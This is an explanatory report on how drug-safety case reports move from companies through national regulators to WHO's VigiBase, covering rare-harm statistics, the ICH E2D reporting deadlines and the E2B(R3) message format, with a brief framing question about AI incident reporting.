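# How drug-safety reports travel from companies to the WHO's global database, and whether AI incident reports could travel the same way

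## The reporting chain and why it was built

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, especially once they are on sale. Much of it depends on individual reports. A doctor who suspects that a medicine has injured a patient tells the company that sells it or a public authority. The company must pass what it learns to a national or regional regulator. National authorities then send their reports to a World Health Organization (WHO) programme. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden maintains the WHO's global database, VigiBase. At the end of 2024 it held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database in the journal *Drug Safety*. Governments built this system because nobody can know everything about a medicine when it goes on sale.

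### What a trial cannot find

Before a regulator lets a company sell a medicine, the company tests it on people in clinical trials. The London physician Sir William Asscher told a conference in 1993 that most licensing authorities approve a drug when only some 3,000 people have taken it. His address opens *Drug Surveillance* (1994), the conference proceedings from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

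Suppose a new drug damages the liver of 1 patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. Each person has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding liver damage, so the chance that all 3,000 avoid it is 0.9999^3,000, or about 0.74. About three times out of four, the trial will end without a single case, even if nobody hides anything or makes a mistake. If doctors then prescribe the drug to a million people, about 100 of them will suffer liver damage.

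The "rule of three" estimates how many patients a trial needs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a rare reaction. If the reaction affects each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 patients, ten times the number in Asscher's typical file. The rule also gives an upper bound on the rate of a reaction that never appeared in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver damage, the 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000, so the drug could still injure up to that share of the people who take it.

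WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002) gives a similar example, a fatal blood disorder that affects 1 patient in 5,000 and that doctors are likely to recognise only after 15,000 have taken the drug. WHO adds that this holds only if the disorder never occurs without the drug or the causal link is plain. Liver injury rarely meets that condition because viruses and alcohol also cause it. If one patient in the trial of 3,000 developed jaundice, the investigators might well put it down to coincidence. Detecting an injury with many possible causes therefore takes at least 3/p patients.

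Asscher thought that trials large enough to predict such reactions would be almost impossible to carry out. He added that trials are also artificial because trial doctors control what their patients take far more tightly than anyone can after the drug reaches the market. He argued that a system that licenses drugs early will sometimes have to revoke a licence through no fault of industry or regulators, and that good monitoring after approval can keep the damage small.

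### Thalidomide and the programme of 1968

Thalidomide, the drug that pushed governments into such monitoring, does not fit this pattern because its harm was common. It went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness. Doctors thought it safer than barbiturates, and it spread to over 50 countries, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. Cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs, were appearing in Germany by 1959, but the Australian obstetrician William McBride did not suggest the connection until 1961, in a letter to *The Lancet*. He had seen malformations in up to 20% of the babies whose mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy, compared with the usual 1.5%, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. A Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany at about the same time. *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting* puts the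 number of affected children at about 10,000, while *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* gives 12,000, with a mortality rate of 40%. The United States escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval for lack of safety data.

At a rate of 20%, following a few dozen exposed pregnancies to birth would have shown that something was badly wrong, but nobody had the job of comparing the cases. Older drugs had caused harm unnoticed for much longer. Jan Venulet, the first head of the WHO programme, estimated in the CIOMS volume that it took 39 years to identify aspirin as a cause of stomach bleeding, and another 20 for the finding to be generally accepted.

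After thalidomide, health authorities in several countries began to collect doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions systematically. One example is the United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme, to which doctors report voluntarily. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, took up the issue in 1962, six months after the disaster became known. It passed a more specific resolution each year until 1967, when it approved a pilot for an international system. The United States paid for the pilot and supplied offices and computers. President Lyndon Johnson wrote that the result would be a worldwide early warning system that would help prevent another thalidomide.

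The pilot began on 7 February 1968 in Alexandria, Virginia, with twelve staff positions. Ten countries that already had national monitoring centres took part: Australia, Canada, Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sent 24,719 reports in two years. In 1970 the Assembly judged the pilot a success, and the centre moved to WHO's headquarters in Geneva.

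Pooling reports across countries makes rare harms easier to notice. If 20,000 people in each of ten countries use the drug that injures the liver of 1 user in 10,000, each country will have about two cases, which nobody is likely to notice, while the ten together will have about twenty. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* states that the programme's purpose is to alert countries to patterns of harm that their local data might not reveal.

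Asscher admired the database, and he concluded that countries should store their reports together but must not add them up, because doctors in different countries notice different things. Skin reactions made up a far larger share of reports from Australia than from elsewhere, and the British and Americans reported more heart problems. His objection is right for calculating how common a reaction is, but it has less force against Venulet's aim of spotting odd cases that one country alone would overlook. Venulet, an experimental pharmacologist by training, admitted that he was dismayed at first by the reports, which were incomplete accounts of patients who were often taking many drugs at once. He came round because some of these accounts turned out to matter.

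No one has a figure for how much harm the programme has prevented. Experts who reviewed it for WHO in the late 1980s found it impossible to express the benefit in lives saved or injuries avoided, but they thought adverse reactions would be harder to discover and control without an international database.

### How the centre came to Uppsala

In 1977 WHO shifted its work on medicines towards giving poorer countries a short list of well-known, essential drugs. It judged that the monitoring programme could end, since adverse-reaction reports seemed to interest mainly the richer countries. This account comes from Lidbeck and Markstedt (1999), *Översyn av stiftelsen för internationell rapportering av läkemedelsbiverkningar*, a review of the centre for the Swedish government. Several countries then discussed how to carry on. Sweden had a well-developed system of drug control and modern software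 in Uppsala for recording adverse reactions, and its government was willing to pay part of the cost.

Sweden and WHO signed an agreement in Geneva on 12 January 1978. The Swedish foreign ministry (Utrikesdepartementet) published the text as *Överenskommelse med Världshälsovårdsorganisationen (WHO) om driften av en WHO-enhet* (1978). Under the agreement, Sweden took over collecting, storing and analysing the reports, and developing ways to get early warning of serious reactions. WHO kept responsibility for policy, for coordination and for deciding which countries took part. Either side could end the arrangement with six months' notice.

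WHO was supposed to pay towards the medical management of the centre, but Lidbeck and Markstedt found that Sweden had ended up financing everything and that the work in Uppsala had largely run independently. The centre started with a staff of three. By 2002 most of its income came from sales of its dictionary of medicines, according to WHO's *Other collaboration* (2002), a note to the organisation's Executive Board. The global end of the drug-safety chain survived because Sweden stepped in when WHO had lost interest, and later because drug companies bought the dictionary.

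### One patient's report

An invented case shows how the reporting chain works. A 54-year-old woman starts taking a newly approved arthritis drug. Five weeks later her skin turns yellow, and a blood test shows liver damage. She has had an **adverse event**, which is anything harmful that happens to a person after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it, so a broken leg would also count.

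Her doctor tests for hepatitis viruses, finds none, asks what she has been taking and begins to suspect the tablets. The suspicion makes the event an **adverse reaction**, meaning an adverse event that the medicine is at least suspected of causing. Nobody has established the cause at this stage, although WHO's glossary defines an adverse reaction as a harmful and unintended response to a drug at normal doses, which seems to imply that the drug caused it. Reporting systems rely on suspicion because a doctor who waited for proof would seldom report anything.

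The doctor may also do nothing. According to an estimate in WHO's 2002 booklet, only 5% of doctors take part in any reporting system. This doctor, however, telephones **the company**, the firm legally responsible for the medicine on that market (officially the marketing authorisation holder). Its safety staff write a **case report**, a structured record of a suspected reaction in one patient (officially an individual case safety report, or ICSR). The European Union's definition, reproduced in the glossary of the contract research firm Winicker Norimed, allows one report to cover several reactions in the same patient. The company must send the report to the regulator. If the case qualifies for expedited reporting, the deadline is 15 calendar days, according to the international guideline as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

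The regulator passes the report to the **national centre**, the body in each country that collects case reports and sends them to the WHO programme. The centre may be part of the regulator, or it may be based in a hospital, a medical school or a poison information centre. The doctor could have reported to the national centre directly. In the CIOMS volume, Ralph Edwards, who ran the Uppsala centre, described this as the usual route in 1993, with companies supplying most of the reports in only a few countries. In most countries, he wrote, the report then goes through a medical assessment of whether the drug is likely to have caused the injury. In the invented case, the assessors can conclude only that it is possible, because they have just one other report like it.

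The national centre removes the names of the patient and the doctor and passes the report to Uppsala. There it joins the reports from every other member country, and staff search for combinations of medicine and reaction that are new or more frequent than expected. Suppose they find eleven more patients, in seven countries, whose livers failed within weeks of starting the same drug. Medical experts read the twelve reports together and doubt that this is coincidence. The centre now has a **signal**, which is information that suggests, but does not prove, a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm, and that deserves investigation. A signal usually takes more than one report, and the number needed depends on how serious the harm is and how good the reports are.

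Information returns from Uppsala to the countries less automatically. Uppsala informs the national centres, and all member countries can examine the collected reports themselves, as *WHODrug*, an account of the centre's medicines dictionary, describes. But the centre has no power over any medicine. In its early years it did not publish the links it found, because Venulet and his colleagues held that this was not their responsibility. The regulator in the woman's country is responsible for questioning the company, looking for other evidence and deciding whether to add a warning to the leaflet, write to doctors or take the drug off the market. If the regulator acts, her doctor learns from it that the suspicion was sound.

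Something close to this happened with erythromycin estolate, an antibiotic. In Venulet's table of the programme's early successes, the WHO centre recognised a signal linking it to jaundice on 30 March 1973, and the follow-up by national centres is dated 28 November. The British and Australian drug-safety committees issued warnings, and Sweden withdrew the product. The case shows that the chain can work from end to end, but it is little evidence of how often it does, because Venulet had run the centre and was choosing his own best examples.

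Like the maker of the arthritis drug, companies that build AI systems are often the first to learn that their product has done harm. Governments are now discussing how to share reports of AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm or, by some definitions, nearly does) across borders. The drug-safety chain is an obvious model, but it was built around harms that a doctor can recognise in a single patient and that a regulator can trace to a named product with one company answerable for it. Could the same chain carry reports of AI incidents, and would warnings come back in time to be useful?

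## What a company must report, and by when

When the doctor calls the company about the woman with yellow skin, the person who takes the call must work out whether the company has enough information to file a case report. If it does, the company must send the report within a fixed number of days set by law.

Most of the definitions come from a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical rules. ICH first adopted it in 2003 and revised it in September 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, published the European version, *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which has been in force since 18 March 2026. EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until 18 September 2026 to adapt their procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration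 (FDA) published the American version, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). The guideline leaves many details to local rules. For these details, companies in the EU still follow EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2017), which EMA plans to revise.

### Four things every case needs

Under the guideline, a company can send a case report only if it has a suspected reaction, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. If any of these is missing, the company must try to obtain it.

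A patient is identifiable if the company has enough detail to show that a particular person exists. The patient's age, age group, sex or initials will do, and no name is needed. If the doctor mentions an elderly patient who turned yellow on the tablets, that is enough, but a mention of "a few patients" is not. A letter stating that twenty patients fell ill, with no further details, counts as no cases until the company can connect the illness to specific people.

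This requirement keeps out duplicates and invented cases, and lets the company go back for more information. But it also means that vague news of twenty injuries can take longer to reach regulators than precise news of one. The guideline separately covers important findings that do not fit into a case report, such as an animal study suggesting that a drug causes birth defects. Companies should tell regulators about these as soon as possible, but the guideline does not specify a number of days.

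The reporter may stay anonymous as long as the company knows that a real person made the report, but must have first-hand knowledge. If a man rings to say that his neighbour had a bad reaction, the report is incomplete, and the company should try to confirm that the neighbour exists. A complaint under a social media username is also incomplete, because a username alone does not prove that a patient or reporter exists.

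Identifying the medicine is harder when several companies sell the same substance. A journal article might describe a patient who went into shock after taking a common antibiotic, but name only the active ingredient. Each manufacturer must then presume that the product was its own unless it can rule this out, for instance because it does not sell the drug in the patient's country. Several companies may therefore report the same patient, and EMA lists this among the common causes of duplicates. The rule allows some double counting so that no manufacturer can avoid reporting by claiming the product was another company's.

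Under the guideline, when a doctor or patient contacts the company unprompted about a reaction, the contact itself implies suspicion, even if the person never mentions a cause. If the company collected the information in an organised way, such as through a study or a patient support programme, it reports the case only if the reporter or its own staff think a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. A message that a patient died, with no account of what happened, gives an outcome but no reaction, so the company reports it only where local rules require it.

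The guideline makes one exception to the need for a patient. Some countries require companies to report near misses, such as when a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription before anyone takes the drug. These reports need only the other three elements.

These elements are the minimum. The US regulation, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR (the official online edition of federal regulations), adds the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number, relevant test results, and whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it. If the woman's liver recovers when she stops the tablets and fails again when she restarts them, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

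### Serious and unexpected

A reaction is **serious** if it kills the patient, puts their life at risk, sends them to hospital or keeps them there longer, disables them in a lasting or significant way, or causes a birth defect. Staff may also class an important medical event as serious if it might endanger the patient or if the patient needs treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay and dependence on the drug both count.

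Seriousness depends on what happened to the patient and what was at stake, so a reaction can be very unpleasant without being serious. A migraine that keeps someone in bed for a day would not normally qualify. A reaction is life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, so a mild rash does not count merely because severe rashes can kill.

The woman with liver damage is a borderline case. She is alive and at home, but her liver may get worse, and an assessor could reasonably call the damage an important medical event. If her doctor admits her to hospital the next day, the case counts as serious.

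A reaction is **unexpected** if the product's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form of it. The American regulation gives the example of liver tissue death, which is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, because it is more severe. If the label mentions only strokes in general, a stroke from a particular kind of vessel inflammation is unexpected because it is more specific. A death from a listed reaction is also unexpected unless the label warns that the reaction can be fatal.

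A reaction such as liver damage is "unexpected" until the drug's label lists it, even if pharmacologists had predicted it from the drug's chemistry. The same reaction can be unexpected in one country and expected in another because their labels differ. A company that is unsure must treat the reaction as unexpected.

This test is meant to identify new information, and it works for a new kind of harm but much less well for a known harm that is becoming more common. Suppose a label lists severe bleeding and a faulty dosing instruction triples the number of cases. Each case on its own is still expected, so in the United States it does not qualify for the fast track unless it is worse than the label describes. Adding a warning to a label therefore slows down later reports of that harm. The EU avoids this problem by requiring fast reports of all serious reactions, whether or not the label lists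 them. Regulators there receive many more urgent reports that contain nothing new, but they do not depend on a company's reading of its own label.

### When the clock starts

The deadline is counted from **day zero**, the day on which anyone working for the company, in any department, first has the four elements of a case. If the doctor mentions the jaundiced woman to a sales representative on 3 March and the representative tells the safety staff ten days later, the report is still due on 18 March, which leaves the safety staff five days.

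A company's reporting deadline can also start when a contractor, such as a call centre, nursing service or market research firm, learns of a case, because what the contractor's staff learn counts as known to the company. Under the guideline, contracts should set out who reports what and how quickly. The company remains responsible if a contractor is late.

Under American law, a firm named on the label as packer or distributor has its own duty to report to the FDA, but it may instead pass serious cases within 5 calendar days to the company that holds the approval. That company then has 15 days from receiving a case to report it, so the FDA may learn of an injury up to 20 days after the distributor does.

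When a case comes from a medical journal article, the reporting period starts when the company, or a service that searches the literature on its behalf, finds enough information in the article to make a case, not when the article is published. The guideline encourages companies to search regularly, and some countries require it.

When a patient posts information about a reaction on a site that the company runs, the time allowed for reporting starts with the post, even if no employee has read it. The company must therefore check its own sites often enough to meet the deadline. It has no duty to search other people's sites, but it must deal with any reaction that an employee reads about on a forum, or that it comes across in a planned study of social media posts. This limit is understandable, since nobody could read everything on the internet, but it gives companies a reason not to look at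 what patients write online, because those that look take on extra work.

New medical information about an old case starts a new 15-day period for a follow-up report. If the company first classed the woman's reaction as not serious and then learns that she is in intensive care, the 15 days run from the day it learns this. Correcting a typing error does not start a new period.

### The deadlines

The American deadlines for medicines on sale come from the regulation already described. Those for trials come from eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. IND stands for "investigational new drug", a drug that the FDA allows a company to test on people. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended, sets the European deadlines for medicines on sale. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Reporting of suspected serious unexpected adverse reactions to the EudraVigilance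 database* gives the European deadlines for trials. EudraVigilance is the EU's database of case reports. Japan has its own ordinance, and its drug regulator also publishes the common guideline, ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025).

| Place and stage | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US, on sale | Serious and unexpected events, from any country | 15 calendar days after first receipt |
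| US, on sale | Other events in the US, apart from those found in studies or journals | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |
| EU, on sale | All serious suspected reactions, from any country | 15 days |
| EU, on sale | Non-serious suspected reactions in the EU | 90 days |
| Japan, on sale | Serious reactions that the label does not list | 15 days |
| Japan, on sale | Most serious reactions that the label does list | 30 days |
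| US, clinical trial | Unexpected suspected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening | 7 calendar days after first receipt |
| US, clinical trial | Other serious and unexpected suspected reactions | 15 calendar days after the sponsor decides that the case qualifies |
| EU, clinical trial | Unexpected suspected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening | 7 days after the sponsor becomes aware |
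| EU, clinical trial | Other serious and unexpected suspected reactions | 15 days after the sponsor becomes aware |

The jaundiced woman's case would reach regulators within 15 days under any of these rules for medicines on sale, if staff class it as serious and the label does not list her reaction. If the label lists it, EU regulators would still receive the report within 15 days. An American regulator might wait more than a year, because the company can include the case in its annual report, which is due within 60 days of the end of the reporting year.

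The shortest deadlines apply to trials, whose sponsors (the companies or institutions that run them) may still be giving the drug to other participants. An American sponsor must send its safety reports to the FDA and to every doctor testing the drug. European rules let a sponsor file an incomplete report first and fill in the gaps later, according to *Safety reporting in the context of a clinical trial*. If a reaction turns out to be fatal after the sponsor classed it as non-fatal, the sponsor has seven days to report the change and eight more to complete the report, under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

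A trial sponsor in the United States must report an event only if there is evidence that the drug may have caused it, a stricter test than applies to a company that receives an unprompted telephone call. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as liver injury is. If the event is uncommon but not strongly associated with drugs, such as a ruptured tendon, it may take one case or several. For events that would happen in the study group even without the drug, such as heart attacks among elderly patients, the sponsor has to compare the people who took the drug with those who did not.

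This is sensible because sick people in trials have many medical problems unrelated to the drug. The weakness is that the 15-day period begins only when the sponsor decides that the case qualifies, so time spent deciding does not count. For deaths and life-threatening reactions, the FDA closed this gap by counting the 7 days from when the sponsor first receives the information.

Trial sponsors in the United States must also report a clinically important rise in how often a known serious reaction occurs. The 15-day rule for medicines on sale does not require this, and companies cover such increases in periodic reports instead.

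All these deadlines start when a company learns of a harm, so they do not limit how long a patient takes to see a doctor or how long the doctor takes to suspect a drug. Each deadline also applies to only one organisation. If the woman's doctor reports to a national authority in the EU instead of to the company, the authority has its own 15 days to send the case to EudraVigilance if it is serious.

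### Reports about the medicine as a whole

In addition to reports of single cases, EU law requires **periodic safety update reports**, which help regulators judge whether a medicine still does more good than harm. In each report, the company summarises the evidence on benefits and risks, including the results of all studies, and assesses the balance between them. It must also give its sales figures and estimate how many people have taken the medicine. This estimate of **exposure** is needed to turn a count of reports into a rate. Forty cases of liver failure among 50,000 patients is a much higher rate than forty among 20 million. Any such rate is rough, however, because cases are under-reported.

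A medicine's authorisation normally fixes how often the company must send these reports. For older authorisations without a fixed schedule, the directive requires a report every six months for the first two years on sale, once a year for the next two and every three years after that. Makers of generics are generally exempt unless a regulator asks for them. When several companies sell the same substance, regulators can align the dates and assess all the reports together, which makes it easier to spot a harm when each company has only part of the evidence.

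American periodic reports focus more on individual cases. The company analyses the urgent reports from the period, attaches the cases it has not yet sent, and lists what it has done in response, such as changing the label or starting a study.

Six months is too long to wait if a company discovers that its medicine may be far more dangerous than anyone thought. The EU calls this an **emerging safety issue**, meaning a problem that may need urgent action from regulators because of its effect on patients or on the balance of benefit and risk. The company must notify the authorities in writing within three working days of concluding that it has one. An example would be a large study that finds twice as many deaths among people taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. No case report could convey that finding, because nobody could tell which of the deaths the drug had caused. EMA set out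 this duty in its Module VI until 2017, then moved it to Module IX, which deals with signals.

The three days for this duty start only when the company judges that its problem is urgent. The deadline for most American trial reports also starts with a judgement. A more concrete American rule, *Other postmarketing reports* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also gives companies three working days. They must alert the FDA within that time of receiving certain information about drugs they have already distributed, such as news that a batch is contaminated, and may do so by telephone. Contamination is easier to establish than a shift in the balance of benefit and risk, so a company has less room to argue about when it knew.

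The directive also requires a company that plans to announce a safety concern publicly to inform the regulators beforehand or at the same time. The announcement must not be misleading.

### What a regulator can check

EU law requires each company to have, at all times, a named **qualified person** for pharmacovigilance who lives and works in the EU and is responsible for its safety system. The company must also keep a master file describing the system and audit the system regularly. If an audit finds an important problem, the company must record the main findings in the file, and it may remove the note only after fixing the problem. Inspectors can ask to see the file.

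EU member states must impose penalties strong enough to deter companies from failing in these duties. For medicines that the EU authorises centrally, fines can reach 5% of a company's annual EU turnover. In the United States, the FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the company does not keep records or send reports. Withdrawal is severe but awkward to carry out, since it would also take a useful drug away from patients.

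The law also tries to make it easier for companies to report honestly. An American company that reports a case does not admit that its drug caused the harm, and can still deny it. Without this protection, a company's lawyers would have a reason to argue over every report before the company sent it. In *EudraVigilance* (2026), a user manual, EMA similarly cautions readers of its public database that a report does not establish that the drug caused the harm.

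Checking whether reports arrive on time is fairly easy. EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025) describes the automatic letters that EMA introduced in September 2025 for national authorities and the 20 companies that send the most reports, and for everyone else from December. Each month, EMA's system compares the date a company says it received its information with the date the report arrived, and sends the company a list of its late cases.

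The calculation covers only reports that companies have sent. If a company learns of 100 serious cases, sends 60 within a week and never sends the other 40, its letter will show a perfect record. A company that sends nothing in a given month gets no letter. The system also relies on the company's own date of receipt, so it cannot detect the delay if a sales representative takes a month to report a case and the safety department enters the day it heard about it.

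In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche, the Swiss drug maker, held about 80,000 reports from a support programme for patients in the United States. The company had not assessed whether they described suspected adverse reactions that it should have passed on to European regulators. The reports included 15,161 deaths, and nobody knew at that point whether the medicines or the patients' illnesses had caused them. In October 2012 EMA opened an infringement procedure against Roche at the request of the European Commission. European regulators also reviewed the medicines involved, and in 2013 they concluded that the lapse had not changed the balance of benefit and risk for any of them.

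That outcome was reassuring about the medicines, but EudraVigilance had no way of showing that the 80,000 reports were missing, because nobody knows in advance how many reports a company ought to send. The inspectors found them because they had the legal power to enter the company and examine its files. To address this kind of lapse, the current guideline requires companies to review everything they receive through patient support programmes for possible reactions, and to bind any contractor running such a programme to pass reactions on.

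An inspector can compare what a company recorded with what it sent, and American companies must keep their records, including raw data and letters, for ten years. But if an employee takes a call and writes nothing down, the inspector has nothing to compare. The regulator must then rely on the patient or doctor to also report directly to the authorities, which EU countries must encourage them to do.

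## The standard message: ICH E2B

Once the company's staff decide that they must report the woman's liver damage, they have to put her case into a form that a regulator's computers can read. Safety reports used to travel on paper forms, such as the British Yellow Card, the American MedWatch form and an international form from CIOMS, or on tape and CD. A company that sold one drug in several countries could end up describing the same patient several times, and the recipients' staff then had to retype the details into a database.

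ICH set out to fix this with a guideline numbered E2B. ICH's expert groups draft each guideline, consult on it and test it. When they agree, ICH recommends the result to the regulators, and each regulator has to bring it into force under its own law. The European Union, Japan and the United States were ICH's original core, and other countries have joined since. According to a set of training slides (ICH, 2026), Brazil became a member in 2018 and was expected to adopt five ICH guidelines, including E2B, within five years.

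A common format reduces the number of converters needed to move cases from companies' databases to regulators'. If 100 companies report to 20 regulators and each regulator requires its own format, the companies need up to 2,000 converters in total (100 × 20). With one common format, each organisation needs only one converter, for a total of 120.

### One patient, ten blocks

The current version of the message is E2B(R3), the third revision. ICH wrote a guide to it for developers of reporting software, and the American edition is FDA's *E2B(R3) Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs) Implementation Guide* (2022). An R3 message is an XML file, in which a labelled tag marks each piece of data so that any program that knows the labels can read it. An electronic envelope around the case identifies the sender, the receiver and the time of sending. A sender can send many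 messages in one batch, but each message holds only one case.

The case itself has ten blocks, and the sender must fill seven of them. The other three are for journal references, study details and test results, which many cases don't have.

The **case identification** block holds the numbers and dates that distinguish one case from another. It also records whether the report came in spontaneously or from a study, and whether the case qualifies for urgent reporting. Urgency is judged by the law where the sender is, so a case marked urgent by an American company is not necessarily urgent in Japan. Separate blocks describe the reporter, who supplied the facts, and the sender, the organisation transmitting them. In the woman's case, the reporter is her doctor and the sender is the company.

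The **patient** block describes one person, which might not be possible in a message about harm from AI. It has fields for age, sex, weight, medical history and earlier medicines, and for the cause of death and autopsy findings if the patient died. If a drug harmed a child in the womb, as thalidomide did, more fields cover the parent.

The **reaction** block repeats for every reaction the patient had. For each, the sender gives the reporter's own words, a code, the dates, the outcome and the country, and marks which of six criteria make it serious. In the previous version, R2, the sender judged seriousness once for the whole case. If the woman had also had a mild headache, a program counting serious reactions in R2 reports could not have distinguished it from her serious liver reaction.

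**Test results** have fields for the value, the unit and the limits of the normal range. R2 accepted any text as the value, so the same field could hold "high" or "840". R3 accepts only numbers in that field and has another field for free text.

The **drug** block also repeats. It covers the suspect medicine and whatever else the patient was taking, but not the medicines used to treat the reaction. Each drug has fields for the dose, the dates, the batch number, the reason for taking it and what the doctor did with the drug afterwards. R2 needed a second entry for the same drug when the dose changed, whereas R3 keeps all the doses under one entry.

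The drug block contains a grid that links every drug to every reaction. For a patient with two drugs and three reactions, the grid has six cells. Each cell can record the time between the first dose and the reaction, whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, and opinions on whether the drug caused the reaction. The doctor and the company can give different opinions.

The last block is the **narrative**, a plain account of what happened, with room for comments from the reporter and the sender. R3 allows 100,000 characters for it, and R2 allows only 20,000. Companies that still have to send both versions may keep their narratives within R2's limit so that the end isn't cut off in the R2 copy.

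### Codes in place of words

Doctors may describe the same reaction as "jaundice", "icterus" or, in France, "jaunisse", and a computer that compared only the words would count three different reactions. The sender therefore adds a code from **MedDRA**, the standard dictionary of medical terms, which ICH developed. R3 uses MedDRA codes for reactions, medical history, test names, causes of death and the condition the drug was meant to treat. All the codes in one report must come from the same edition. Subscribers can propose changes to the dictionary, which an international group of physicians reviews.

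Coding still takes judgement. A coder might record the woman's condition as jaundice, liver injury or raised liver enzymes, and each choice would group her with different patients. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson et al., 2026) notes that reaction codes are more ambiguous than drug codes, so two reports about the same patient are more likely to disagree on the reaction. This is a good reason for R3 to keep the reporter's own words next to the code.

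Medicines need codes as well, because a brand name from one country may mean nothing in another. R3 has fields for identifiers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for products, substances, dose forms and routes of administration. Regulators may use their own terms until the ISO ones are ready. Brazil's regulator instead required WHODrug, the Uppsala centre's dictionary of medicines, which the centre also uses to code the drugs in VigiBase. Countries, languages, sexes and units of measurement also have international codes.

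Then there is the information that nobody has. An empty field is ambiguous, since the doctor may not have known the answer or the company may never have asked. R3 has codes for the reason, and they include:

- **Unknown:** there is a proper answer, but the sender does not know it.
- **Asked but unknown:** someone asked the patient or the doctor, who could not say.
- **Not asked:** nobody tried to find out.
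- **Not applicable:** the question makes no sense here, such as the last menstrual period of a man.
- **Masked:** the sender has the answer but is withholding it, for instance because of privacy law.

R2 had no such codes. They help later readers judge whether a phone call might fill a gap, which is more likely if the code is "not asked" than if it is "asked but unknown". The guide acknowledges that the masking code may itself breach confidentiality, because it reveals that the information exists.

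### The woman with liver damage, encoded

Suppose the woman lives in Ireland and started the tablets on 26 January 2026. Her skin turned yellow five weeks later, and her doctor told the company on 3 March. The table shows some of the fields the company might fill in. The company name and test values are invented.

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case identification | Worldwide case number | IE-ACMEPHARM-00417 |
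| Case identification | Type of report | 1 (spontaneous) |
| Case identification | Date first received | 3 March 2026 |
| Case identification | Date of most recent information | 3 March 2026 |
| Case identification | Meets local criteria for urgent reporting | True |
| Reporter | Qualification and country | Physician, IE |
| Patient | Name or initials | Masked |
| Patient | Age at onset, and sex | 54 years, female |
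| Reaction | Reporter's words | "Skin turned yellow" |
| Reaction | MedDRA term | Jaundice |
| Reaction | Seriousness | Other medically important condition |
| Reaction | Start date and outcome | 2 March 2026, not recovered |
| Tests | Alanine aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) | 840 units per litre, normal up to 40 |
| Tests | Hepatitis B and C viruses | Negative |
| Drug | Role | Suspect |
| Drug | Start and last dose | 26 January and 2 March 2026 |
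| Drug | Batch number | Asked but unknown |
| Drug | Action taken | Drug withdrawn |
| Drug and reaction | Time from first dose to reaction | 35 days |
| Drug and reaction | Opinion on cause | Doctor: probable. Company: possible |
| Narrative | Case summary | "A 54-year-old woman developed jaundice five weeks after starting treatment for arthritis…" |

A program can sort and count nearly all of this without interpreting any prose. A regulator who wants to know whether the woman drinks heavily or was also taking paracetamol, both of which can injure the liver, would probably look in the medical history, the list of other drugs and the narrative. The quality of those entries depends on the questions the company's staff asked on the telephone.

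### How a case keeps its identity

The case number in the table combines a country code, a short name for the organisation and that organisation's own number for the case. It appears in two fields, one for the sender's number and one for the **worldwide case number**. When a company creates the first electronic report of a case, the two numbers are identical.

The sender's number and the worldwide number begin to differ when someone passes the report on. A regulator that forwards the woman's case puts its own number in the sender's field and adds the company's number to a list of earlier ones. Neither the regulator nor anyone who handles the report later may change the worldwide number, even if the company merges with another and changes its name. Recipients must accept that number as it is, even if its country code is no longer in use.

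An organisation that only forwards a case may not omit or change the medical information in it. It may add comments and its own opinion on the cause, translate the text into English, update the codes to a newer version of MedDRA and revise the judgement on seriousness. The doctor's account of the yellow skin should therefore reach Uppsala intact, even if three organisations along the way disagreed about what it meant.

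A worldwide number can only link reports that descend from the same first message. If two companies read the same journal article and each create a report from it, the patient's case will have two worldwide numbers, and someone has to find the duplicate another way. Matching by number can also produce errors. When Barrett and colleagues searched VigiBase for American cases by FDA number, they linked some to the wrong reports because other national databases use similar numbers.

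Cases can change after the company has sent them. If the woman goes into hospital on 9 March and her doctor tells the company that day, the company sends the whole case again under the same number, with hospitalisation marked and 9 March as the date of the most recent information. Every version also includes the date and time it was created, to the second, and the receiver treats the latest version as current.

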